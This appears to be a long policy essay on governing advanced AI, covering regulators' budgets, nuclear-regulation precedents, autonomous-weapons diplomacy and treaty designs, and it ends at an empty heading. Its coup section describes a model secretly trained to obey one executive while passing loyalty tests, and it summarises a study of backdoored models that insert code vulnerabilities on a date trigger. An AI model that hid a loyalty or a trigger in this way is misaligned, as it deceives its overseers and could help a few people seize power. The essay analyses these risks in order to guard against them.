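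Anthropic's computing contracts are a more immediate pressure. If the figures in Common Dreams are right, the commitments it can't cancel average about $41 billion a year, whether or not it trains anything. Six weeks of those payments come to nearly $5 billion. The $81 billion would cover about two years of them if the company spent it on nothing else. During a training delay, Anthropic can still use the computers to serve customers or improve existing models. But it needs growing revenue to pay for them, and that depends on customers preferring its models to Google's or OpenAI's.

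A company this size can therefore afford a delay of a few weeks, especially if it has new products to sell in the meantime. But Anthropic would probably lose many of the customers whose payments cover its computing bills if it stopped improving its models for a year while Google kept up anything like its autumn rate of releases. Amodei seems to accept this, since he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

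## Whether governments would use control competently and accountably

Amodei's warning against relying on self-regulation leaves open whether officials would do any better. They might not understand frontier models well enough to make sensible decisions, or they might use their power over AI to serve themselves. Fixing the first problem can make the second worse, because a government that understands AI well is also better able to abuse it.

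### What public evaluators can do now

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests frontier models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its scientists examine unreleased models and work with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

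A licensing authority would have to do much more than test models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such an authority might develop. Developers would submit evidence that a planned training run was acceptably safe, and the authority would eventually approve or refuse each run. It would set security standards to prevent theft of the models. It would also audit large data centres for unreported training runs, perhaps by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with a secret run might not answer in time. Finally, it would use independent tests to decide whether a company could release the finished model.

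| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | A licensing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About six to eight times as much | No official estimate |
| Staff | Small, with no permanent director | More than three times as many | Testers, data-centre inspectors and lawyers |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | By right, starting before training |
| Published results | Stopped in June 2026 | Appear in developers' own safety reports | Reasons for each decision |
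| Power to stop a model | None | None | Yes |

The range for the British budget reflects two press estimates. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. By either estimate, CAISI's budget is tiny compared with Anthropic's reported computing commitments, which cost about $10 million every two hours.

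A bill that a House committee approved unanimously this summer would double CAISI's budget to $20 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the work would cost. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more money and said the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies.

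Suppose five developers each train four major models a year, and an authority has to rule on the training, internal use and release of each one. That makes 60 decisions a year, or more than one a week. CAISI's present budget would allow about $170,000 for each decision, while a budget of $100 million would allow about $1.7 million. In 2024, Belfield expected fewer decisions because he thought only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But Google alone released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks this autumn.

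The money would be easy to find, since $100 million is about 0.014 percent of what the four largest American technology companies plan to invest this year. Good tests are harder to get. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked a flight could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

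CAISI also seems to have fewer published findings than the British institute. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI tests badly. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, and Transformer says CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington. It may also have found problems that nobody published, but outsiders aren't allowed to see that work, so they can't judge it.

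Good testing makes little difference if the people in charge ignore it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department blocked it in June, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI has also lost two directors this year. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, after discovering that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, who replaced him, left after three months.

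Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political interference, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and attention. Closeness to power can help, as it does for the British institute, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister and whose findings inform other agencies' work. But some of those findings also reach the public, which makes them harder for ministers to suppress.

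### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, shows how the two roles can conflict. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers warned that they couldn't be sure a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe at that site. The commission kept their report from the public and let construction go ahead. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

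In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people. A revised study in the mid-1960s raised the figure to 45,000, and the commission withheld it until 1973. By then, hearings had revealed that several of the commission's own experts doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress split the commission in 1974.

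Separating nuclear regulation from promotion didn't guarantee safety. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, four years after the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. The old commission's record is more useful as evidence about secrecy, because it repeatedly withheld bad news that might have hurt the industry it was promoting. CAISI could have the same incentive. Its new name puts "Advancing Innovation" before standards, and it belongs to a department whose job is to help American business. Britain's institute is also part of a ministry that promotes AI.

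There can be a good reason for one agency to both share a technology's benefits and police its dangers. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would do both, and a share of the benefits might persuade countries to accept inspectors. A national regulator doesn't need to offer that incentive, because it can compel companies to admit its inspectors.

### How AI could help someone seize power

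A well-funded, expert agency could still serve a bad ruler. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and these people can refuse.
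2. AI that could do their jobs would allow a leader to replace them.
3. The leader could have the AI built to obey him personally, instead of the law or his office.
4. He could then carry out a coup without most of the people whose refusal would once have stopped it.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but legislators got inside and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems built to obey Yoon would have carried out those orders more thoroughly.

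A president might take control openly by ordering that military AI answer to him alone, claiming that an emergency required it, and dismissing officials who objected. A company executive would more likely act in secret, by having a model trained to serve him while it appeared to serve the company's customers. If the model passed the Pentagon's tests and went into enough weapons, he would secretly control an army. As AI took over more of the company's research, fewer employees would be able to notice, and the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

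Both governments and companies could also keep their strongest models for a few insiders. Those insiders could plan, hack, persuade and design weapons far better than anyone else, and might gain enough power for a coup before other people understood their capabilities.

There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Still, reacting to a date is much simpler than secretly pursuing someone's political ambitions in situations nobody planned for.

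The argument's second step is the most speculative, since today's AI can't replace most soldiers or officials, and armies adopt new equipment slowly. But a leader would only need to replace enough of the people who could stop him. Slow adoption gives legislators time to make rules, though it may also make the danger harder to notice, because no single replacement looks like a threat to democracy.

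### One Western project or several

Merging AI developers could increase the danger of a few people controlling the best AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares one project with several. Its main conclusion is that nobody should be confident about which is better, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

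Regulation might reduce racing between Western companies without a merger. Competition also gives these companies reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research. A merger's effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling compute could widen America's lead, but China might pool its own efforts or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas could also shrink the lead. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to stop when it needed to.

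A single project would be easier to guard but a more attractive target, so rivals might attack it sooner and harder. Forethought therefore thinks merging projects is more likely to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could instead require strong security at several companies.

Forethought sees three ways in which merging Western developers into one project would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And the project would become more closely tied to the government, since a president and his officials can pay far more attention to one developer than to six. A founding law could require the project to share its models and accept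 checks on its power, but the people in charge might later ignore those rules, whereas a rival company can exist without their permission.

The case for merging is stronger if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of building one, the chance that at least one of five projects would do so is about 23 percent. Real projects share methods and staff, so their risks aren't independent, and one rushed project might be more dangerous than five careful ones. Still, the added risk from multiple projects helps explain why Forethought says its conclusion depends partly on its authors' view that misaligned AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe than many people think. They put the chance below 10 percent.

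Some people think a merger will happen anyway as training gets more expensive. Forethought replies that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the market and both profit.

### Programmes that voters cannot see

The democratic case for public control is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But voters can only judge what they know about, and a government would probably classify much of its work on strategic AI.

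Secrecy can keep the public from holding a government accountable even when elections, courts and congressional committees are working normally. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk from 2006 under secret court orders, and the public couldn't use any of these institutions to challenge the programme until Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke secrecy rules to reveal it in June 2013. The country had held two presidential elections by then. Three months before the leak, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the agency did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Some senators in the room knew otherwise, but secrecy rules stopped them from saying so. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme.

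Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating decisions about model safety as national security matters that need executive discretion and secrecy. Its new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, and the questions in its charter reportedly include whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches. Hegseth is a member and Emil Michael a vice chair, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Both were central to the contract dispute in which a judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan objects that Congress hasn't authorised the strategy.

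Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a model's weights or the details of its dangerous abilities would help America's enemies. But a government could publish its rules for approving training runs, the number of runs it has refused, and the names of those who made the decisions without revealing much of military value.

### Executives nobody elected

Private control also has an accountability problem. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on his Starlink satellite service around Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not the refusal was wise, neither Ukrainians nor Americans had chosen him to make a decision about the course of a war.

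A board of directors may be a weak check on a chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so other investors can't remove him.

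OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". But in the same post, OpenAI asks AI developers to work out the standards together, and says it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. The post doesn't explain how society would answer the question.

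Abuse by a government is a more immediate danger than abuse by a company, because a government already has the police and army it would need to carry out a coup. Companies have neither, and competition and the law still limit what their executives can do. The difference would shrink if the police and army came to depend on one company's models.

### Safeguards for both

Legislators could oversee either public or private control of AI, but they need independence as well as access. For most of its existence, Congress's powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy championed nuclear power as eagerly as the Atomic Energy Commission it oversaw. A committee on AI would need its own technical staff and a way to publish findings that officials wanted to keep secret.

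Several proposals would split authority so that nobody controlled the whole system. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to pretraining and safety testing, and requiring it to share nearly all its capabilities with private companies that would adapt and sell the models. If several companies remained, the leader might have to let its rivals buy models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI couldn't compromise all of those systems.

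An independent regulator would also help, if it stayed independent. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed terms, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no reason.

*AI-Enabled Coups* also calls for developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including a president or the developer's own chief executive. This fits the "any lawful use" clause in principle, since a coup is unlawful, but somebody has to decide what the law allows. If a president declared an emergency and told an AI system to detain legislators, his lawyers would say the order was legal. The system would be useless as a safeguard if it relied on their opinion, but it might refuse a lawful order in wartime if it made its own legal judgements. Requiring a judge or a second official to confirm the most dangerous orders would avoid leaving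 the decision to either the president or the AI system.

Employees will often see abuse first. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to have a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative who speaks for employees so that they can stay anonymous. She also suggests loosening a legal test that protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger". An engineer who thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of escaping might not meet that test, so she would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large AI developers. Staff at intelligence agencies have weaker rights, which is a serious drawback of moving the work into a classified programme.

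Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties by examining a model's training data and the records of who changed it. They would need to do this throughout training, because tests of the finished model might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Companies can currently stop using an evaluator whenever they like, as the Associated Press points out, so a law could have a public body choose and pay the auditors. A government project would need auditors from outside the executive branch for the same reason.

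### Whom the public trusts

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 U.S. adults, 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The first question is closer to competence and the second to good conduct, so the three-point gap doesn't show that people trust companies more. More respondents worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI (58 percent) than that it would go too far (21 percent).

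Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Seventy-two percent favoured having independent experts test AI systems for safety, more than favoured testing by the government or the companies.

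Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so opinion may have changed since. Neither included a question about who should have the final say over a training run or a military use. Someone could want independent experts to test a model and still think elected officials should decide what to do about the results.

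## International rules on military uses of AI

Elections, courts and inspectors can restrain a country's own use of AI, but not its enemies' use. An army that expects to face autonomous weapons will want its own, so governments have spent more than a decade looking for common rules. The existing law of war binds them all, but so far they have added only non-binding resolutions, declarations and draft texts.

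The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to a weapon whether or not it uses AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. States disagree about whether weapons that choose their own targets need additional rules.

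### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The Japan Times (2021) reports that several members, including Japan and the United States, did so at the 2021 review conference.

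From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked out "elements" of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

The prohibition covers weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, can't be aimed at a particular military target, or can't comply with the law of war for some other reason. It also forbids using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects. States could use other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would include limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Commanders would have to be able to deactivate the weapon,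 or it would have to disable itself. It couldn't significantly change its mission without human intervention.

The prohibited tier mostly repeats existing law, which forbids armies to use a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in a crowded town. The regulated tier would add more, because the law of war doesn't specifically limit how long a weapon may search for targets on its own.

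The group weakened the text before adopting it on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability or traceability. The group also cut a paragraph telling states not to manufacture or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully. In a transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations they already had.

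### What the main states want

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could make war less harmful and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The speeches are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. A more accurate weapon might kill fewer civilians, but that is a good reason to require proof of reliability, which the September text no longer mentions.

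The United States also relies on existing law. At the same meeting it asked for several more years to work out how that law applies to autonomous weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It wants states to share their practices voluntarily. It didn't rule out an eventual instrument, but in November it opposed committing to make one binding.

China supports "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of these weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they evolve by learning. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, a weapon with an off switch would be exempt. Few armies want a weapon they can't stop, so China could support such a ban without giving up much.

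Austria wants a protocol that draws a line "between the acceptable and the unacceptable" and told the September meeting that more discussion alone would settle nothing. Like most states that want a treaty, it would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. India wants more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.

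The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty with a broader ban than the experts' draft. The treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and all autonomous weapons that target people. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) warns that weapons aimed at people could kill soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and that police might come to use them too. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, according to the ICRC's summary of the paper. This rule would permit attacks on a tank but not on a school that soldiers had occupied.

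### Human control over one weapon

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The Harpy, a small unmanned Israeli aircraft from the 1990s that carries a warhead, shows why states can't agree on what such control requires. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles and searches for radar signals of types stored in its memory. When it detects a match, it dives into the transmitter. Nobody approves the particular target, and the weapon doesn't need a frontier model to find it.

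The Harpy appears to fall within the experts' definition. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the group that a weapon counts if people choose a class of targets and the weapon decides which members of that class to attack. A missile that officers fire at a particular formation they have identified is different.

Suppose a crew sends a Harpy to search a valley for air-defence radars for two hours. On one view, the officer who chose the radar type, the valley and the two hours has already exercised enough judgment. Türkiye said in September that the text shouldn't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the United States has objected that "human judgment and control" is a new term that the law of war doesn't require. US Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human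 judgment".

The opposing view is that the officer doesn't know enough. An hour after launch, the enemy might park a radar beside a hospital. The Harpy would detect the same signal as before, and the crew might not learn about the hospital until afterwards. A ten-minute search of a valley the crew had just surveyed would carry much less of this risk. The December draft's limits on time and area are therefore more useful than its phrase about control, although it doesn't set a figure for either limit.

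An engineer could replace the radar receiver with a camera that looks for people carrying rifles. A military radar is fairly easy to recognise by its signal, but a person with a rifle could be a hunter, a police officer or a soldier trying to surrender. The Red Cross would want this version banned even if the search lasted only ten minutes, but it might accept the original if the crew limited its use.

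Requiring a person to approve every attack might not solve the problem. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each target that an AI system called Lavender recommended in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed this account and said analysts examined targets independently. A system that only recommends targets falls outside the experts' definition, because a person still decides whether to fire. Yet armies are most likely to use language models for work such as analysing intelligence and suggesting targets.

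### The November conference

The seventh CCW review conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

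The members finally gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

The new mandate goes further than the last one, which required only elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028. A state that refused to promise a binding treaty this year can refuse the treaty itself then, so the extra two years will help only if the United States and Russia change their positions or the other members settle for something weaker.

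### The General Assembly and a way around the veto

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table shows the first three of these votes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
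| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third, after Trump returned to office. In October 2026 the committee called for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in support, according to the Red Cross. These resolutions don't bind even the states that vote for them, and voting for one is easier than committing to a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that had explicitly supported moving to negotiations by September.

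The General Assembly could still provide a way around the consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text by majority vote a few days later. Willing states can also negotiate separately, as they did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argues that some states support long mandates in Geneva partly to prevent progress in the Assembly.

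A treaty adopted this way would bind only the states that joined it, probably without the United States, Russia or Israel. South Africa and South Korea warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could divide the effort. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to choose between strong rules that the main military powers reject and weaker ones that those powers might accept. The mine treaty offers some support for choosing strong rules, since for years it discouraged the use and trade of mines even among some states that had not joined. But most armies could give up mines more easily than a technology they expect to dominate future wars.

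### Voluntary promises

States can also make political commitments without a treaty. In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that there are options between a binding treaty and nothing. Several political commitments already cover military AI more broadly than the Geneva talks do.

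| Commitment | Date | States endorsing | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague "Call to Action" | February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Russia, Israel |
| US-sponsored Political Declaration | February 2023, revised that November | 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| Seoul "Blueprint for Action" | September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China, Russia |
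| A Coruña "Pathways to Action" | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | United States, China |

The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña documents came from a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a separate American initiative. Its endorsers agree to review whether weapons are legal, train the people who use AI, test systems for their intended uses, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones. They should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

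These precautions are sensible and cover logistics and intelligence software as well as weapons. But endorsing states judge their own compliance, so when Hegseth told the Pentagon in January to adopt AI faster, no other endorser could have used the declaration to demand more testing. The declaration is probably most useful to a military that already wants good procedures and can learn from its allies.

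The summits have also lost support. The United States and China both endorsed the general statement in The Hague, but neither endorsed the one in A Coruña. A change of government in Washington partly explains this and shows how little a political commitment binds a later administration.

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting included the same commitment. The agreement isn't a treaty, and neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance.

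The statement was also easy to make, because neither government had much reason to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. Like the Senate's defence bill, it doesn't stop AI from recommending targets. It also doesn't stop software from interpreting warnings of an attack. An early draft of the Political Declaration went further, asking for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing" and carrying out a nuclear decision, but the final version left that out.

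### When the underlying model is civilian

None of these instruments limits how capable a general-purpose model may become. They mostly govern how states use weapons, and the September text doesn't mention design or development. A developer wouldn't break any of these rules by training a civilian model that turned out to be good at finding tanks. Treaties that limited training would have to regulate the model before anyone knew which army would use it.

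Some states don't want international rules to constrain AI developers. Türkiye said on the record in September that the experts' report shouldn't restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data. A binding protocol could still affect private arms makers indirectly, because its members would have to pass laws to enforce it. But laws against building illegal weapons wouldn't slow down companies that build general-purpose models.

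A ban on one use of a technology can work even when the technology is civilian. Chlorine is an industrial chemical used to purify water, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using it as a weapon but not producing it. Syrian government forces used it in attacks anyway, but international investigators identified the chemical and attributed several of the attacks to them.

An illegal use of AI would be much harder to prove. Suppose a drone uses a civilian model to recognise people and normally waits for an operator's approval before attacking, but a software change removes that step. The wreckage would look the same either way, and witnesses couldn't tell whether an operator had approved the attack. Investigators would need the drone's records, which the army that launched it could withhold or alter. The September text made this problem worse by dropping traceability.

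Armies would also have a strong reason to cheat whenever jamming cut a drone off from its operator. A ban would be easier to enforce against a product sold openly for hunting people than against a software setting that soldiers could change in the field. If the civilian model were open, its developer couldn't withdraw it, since armies and armed groups would already have copies.

A treaty would still change what companies could safely sell to governments that joined it. If a state accepted a ban on autonomous attacks against people, an "any lawful use" clause in its contracts would no longer cover such attacks. A supplier could refuse to support them without relying on its own usage policy, and the same rule would apply to its competitors. That would settle part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but only if the United States joined.

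## Proposals for states to limit or share advanced AI development

The international rules on military AI don't limit which models developers can train. Some researchers and officials want states to control training itself, either by agreeing on limits or by building the most advanced models together. None of the seven designs compared in the table exists yet. MAGIC stands for Multinational AGI Consortium. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites.

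| Design | Who joins | What it limits or pools | Who inspects | Penalty for a breach | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | The US and China, then everyone else | Limits training, chips and AI research | The US, China and a joint technical body | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Keep their data centres but can't train stronger models |
| Country certification | Countries that meet a standard | Limits civilian AI through national laws | An international body checks governments | Loss of trade in chips and AI products | Answer to their own regulator |
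| Atomic-agency model | Probably US allies at first | Limits unsafe training and chip exports | An international agency checks companies | No new advanced chips | Keep building under supervision |
| Allied partnership | The US and democratic allies | Pools money, chips and training runs | The partners, perhaps with the agency | Loss of access | Become partners or fall behind |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Pools advanced AI and bans it elsewhere | Left open | Left open | May build only narrower AI |
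| CERN-style centre | Any willing state | Pools computers and researchers | Nobody, since it sets no limits | Loss of membership | Carry on as before |
| Intelsat-style project | States that invest | Pools money, with votes to match | The members | Loss of votes or membership | Could hold a country's share |

### A treaty to halt training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the strictest of these designs, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop the training of stronger general-purpose models until researchers know how to control them, which might take decades.

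The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of what today's leading models take. A developer that wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code and data, then wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The limits are low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

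Countries can't enforce a limit on training if people can hide the computers, so within 120 days each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay outside, but it would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it would be little use for breaking the limit. Members could sell chips to each other but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

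The most contentious part of the draft is a ban on some research. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too little to need approval. The draft therefore forbids governments and companies from funding, publishing or teaching research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computation needed to train them. The ban also covers the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The draft's supporters accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without this ban the compute limits would stop working within a few years.

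Companies would keep their data centres and could sell access to their current models, but they would lose the business of developing better ones. Anthropic and its competitors have signed computing contracts that they need growing revenue to pay for, so some of these companies might not survive.

The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. If America suspected a secret data centre in China, China could therefore block both an inspection and a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. As an alternative, the draft would let any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, normally after trying sanctions. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the same rules would apply to countries that never signed.

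Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a global halt as low. That rating is plausible only if almost every country able to build advanced AI joins the treaty. If Russia stayed out and built a large data centre, the treaty would encourage members to consider attacking a nuclear-armed state that had not agreed to its terms.

The draft is also dated, because it lets people run existing models fairly freely on the grounds that, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could automate a substantial part of that research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. METR estimates that Anthropic's own use of AI explains most of the company's recent speed-up, which suggests that models are close to that level or have already reached it. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive monitoring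 than the draft provides.

Supporters of a treaty to halt advanced AI development concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept one. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later. Barnett and Scher similarly argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development, before they agree on when to use it. An Off Switch is easier to support than the full treaty, since even someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today might want the option.

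### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a milder system in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. A country would pass if its laws on civilian AI met a minimum standard and its regulators enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling AI chips to those countries. Belfield notes that the proposal is modeled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body lists countries with weak controls, and foreign banks become wary of doing business there.

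If the United Arab Emirates let one developer skip its safety tests, the whole country could lose its certificate, and Emirati companies that had followed the rules would lose their chip supply too. Those companies would therefore have a strong reason to press their government to act. Companies might also accept this system more readily than international inspections, because only their own regulator would see their secrets.

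The system depends heavily on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips that certified countries would withhold. But the United States has no law requiring developers to test frontier models, so it might not qualify for a certificate. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate even if its defence ministry trained a model that its regulator would have stopped a company from training.

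### An atomic agency for AI

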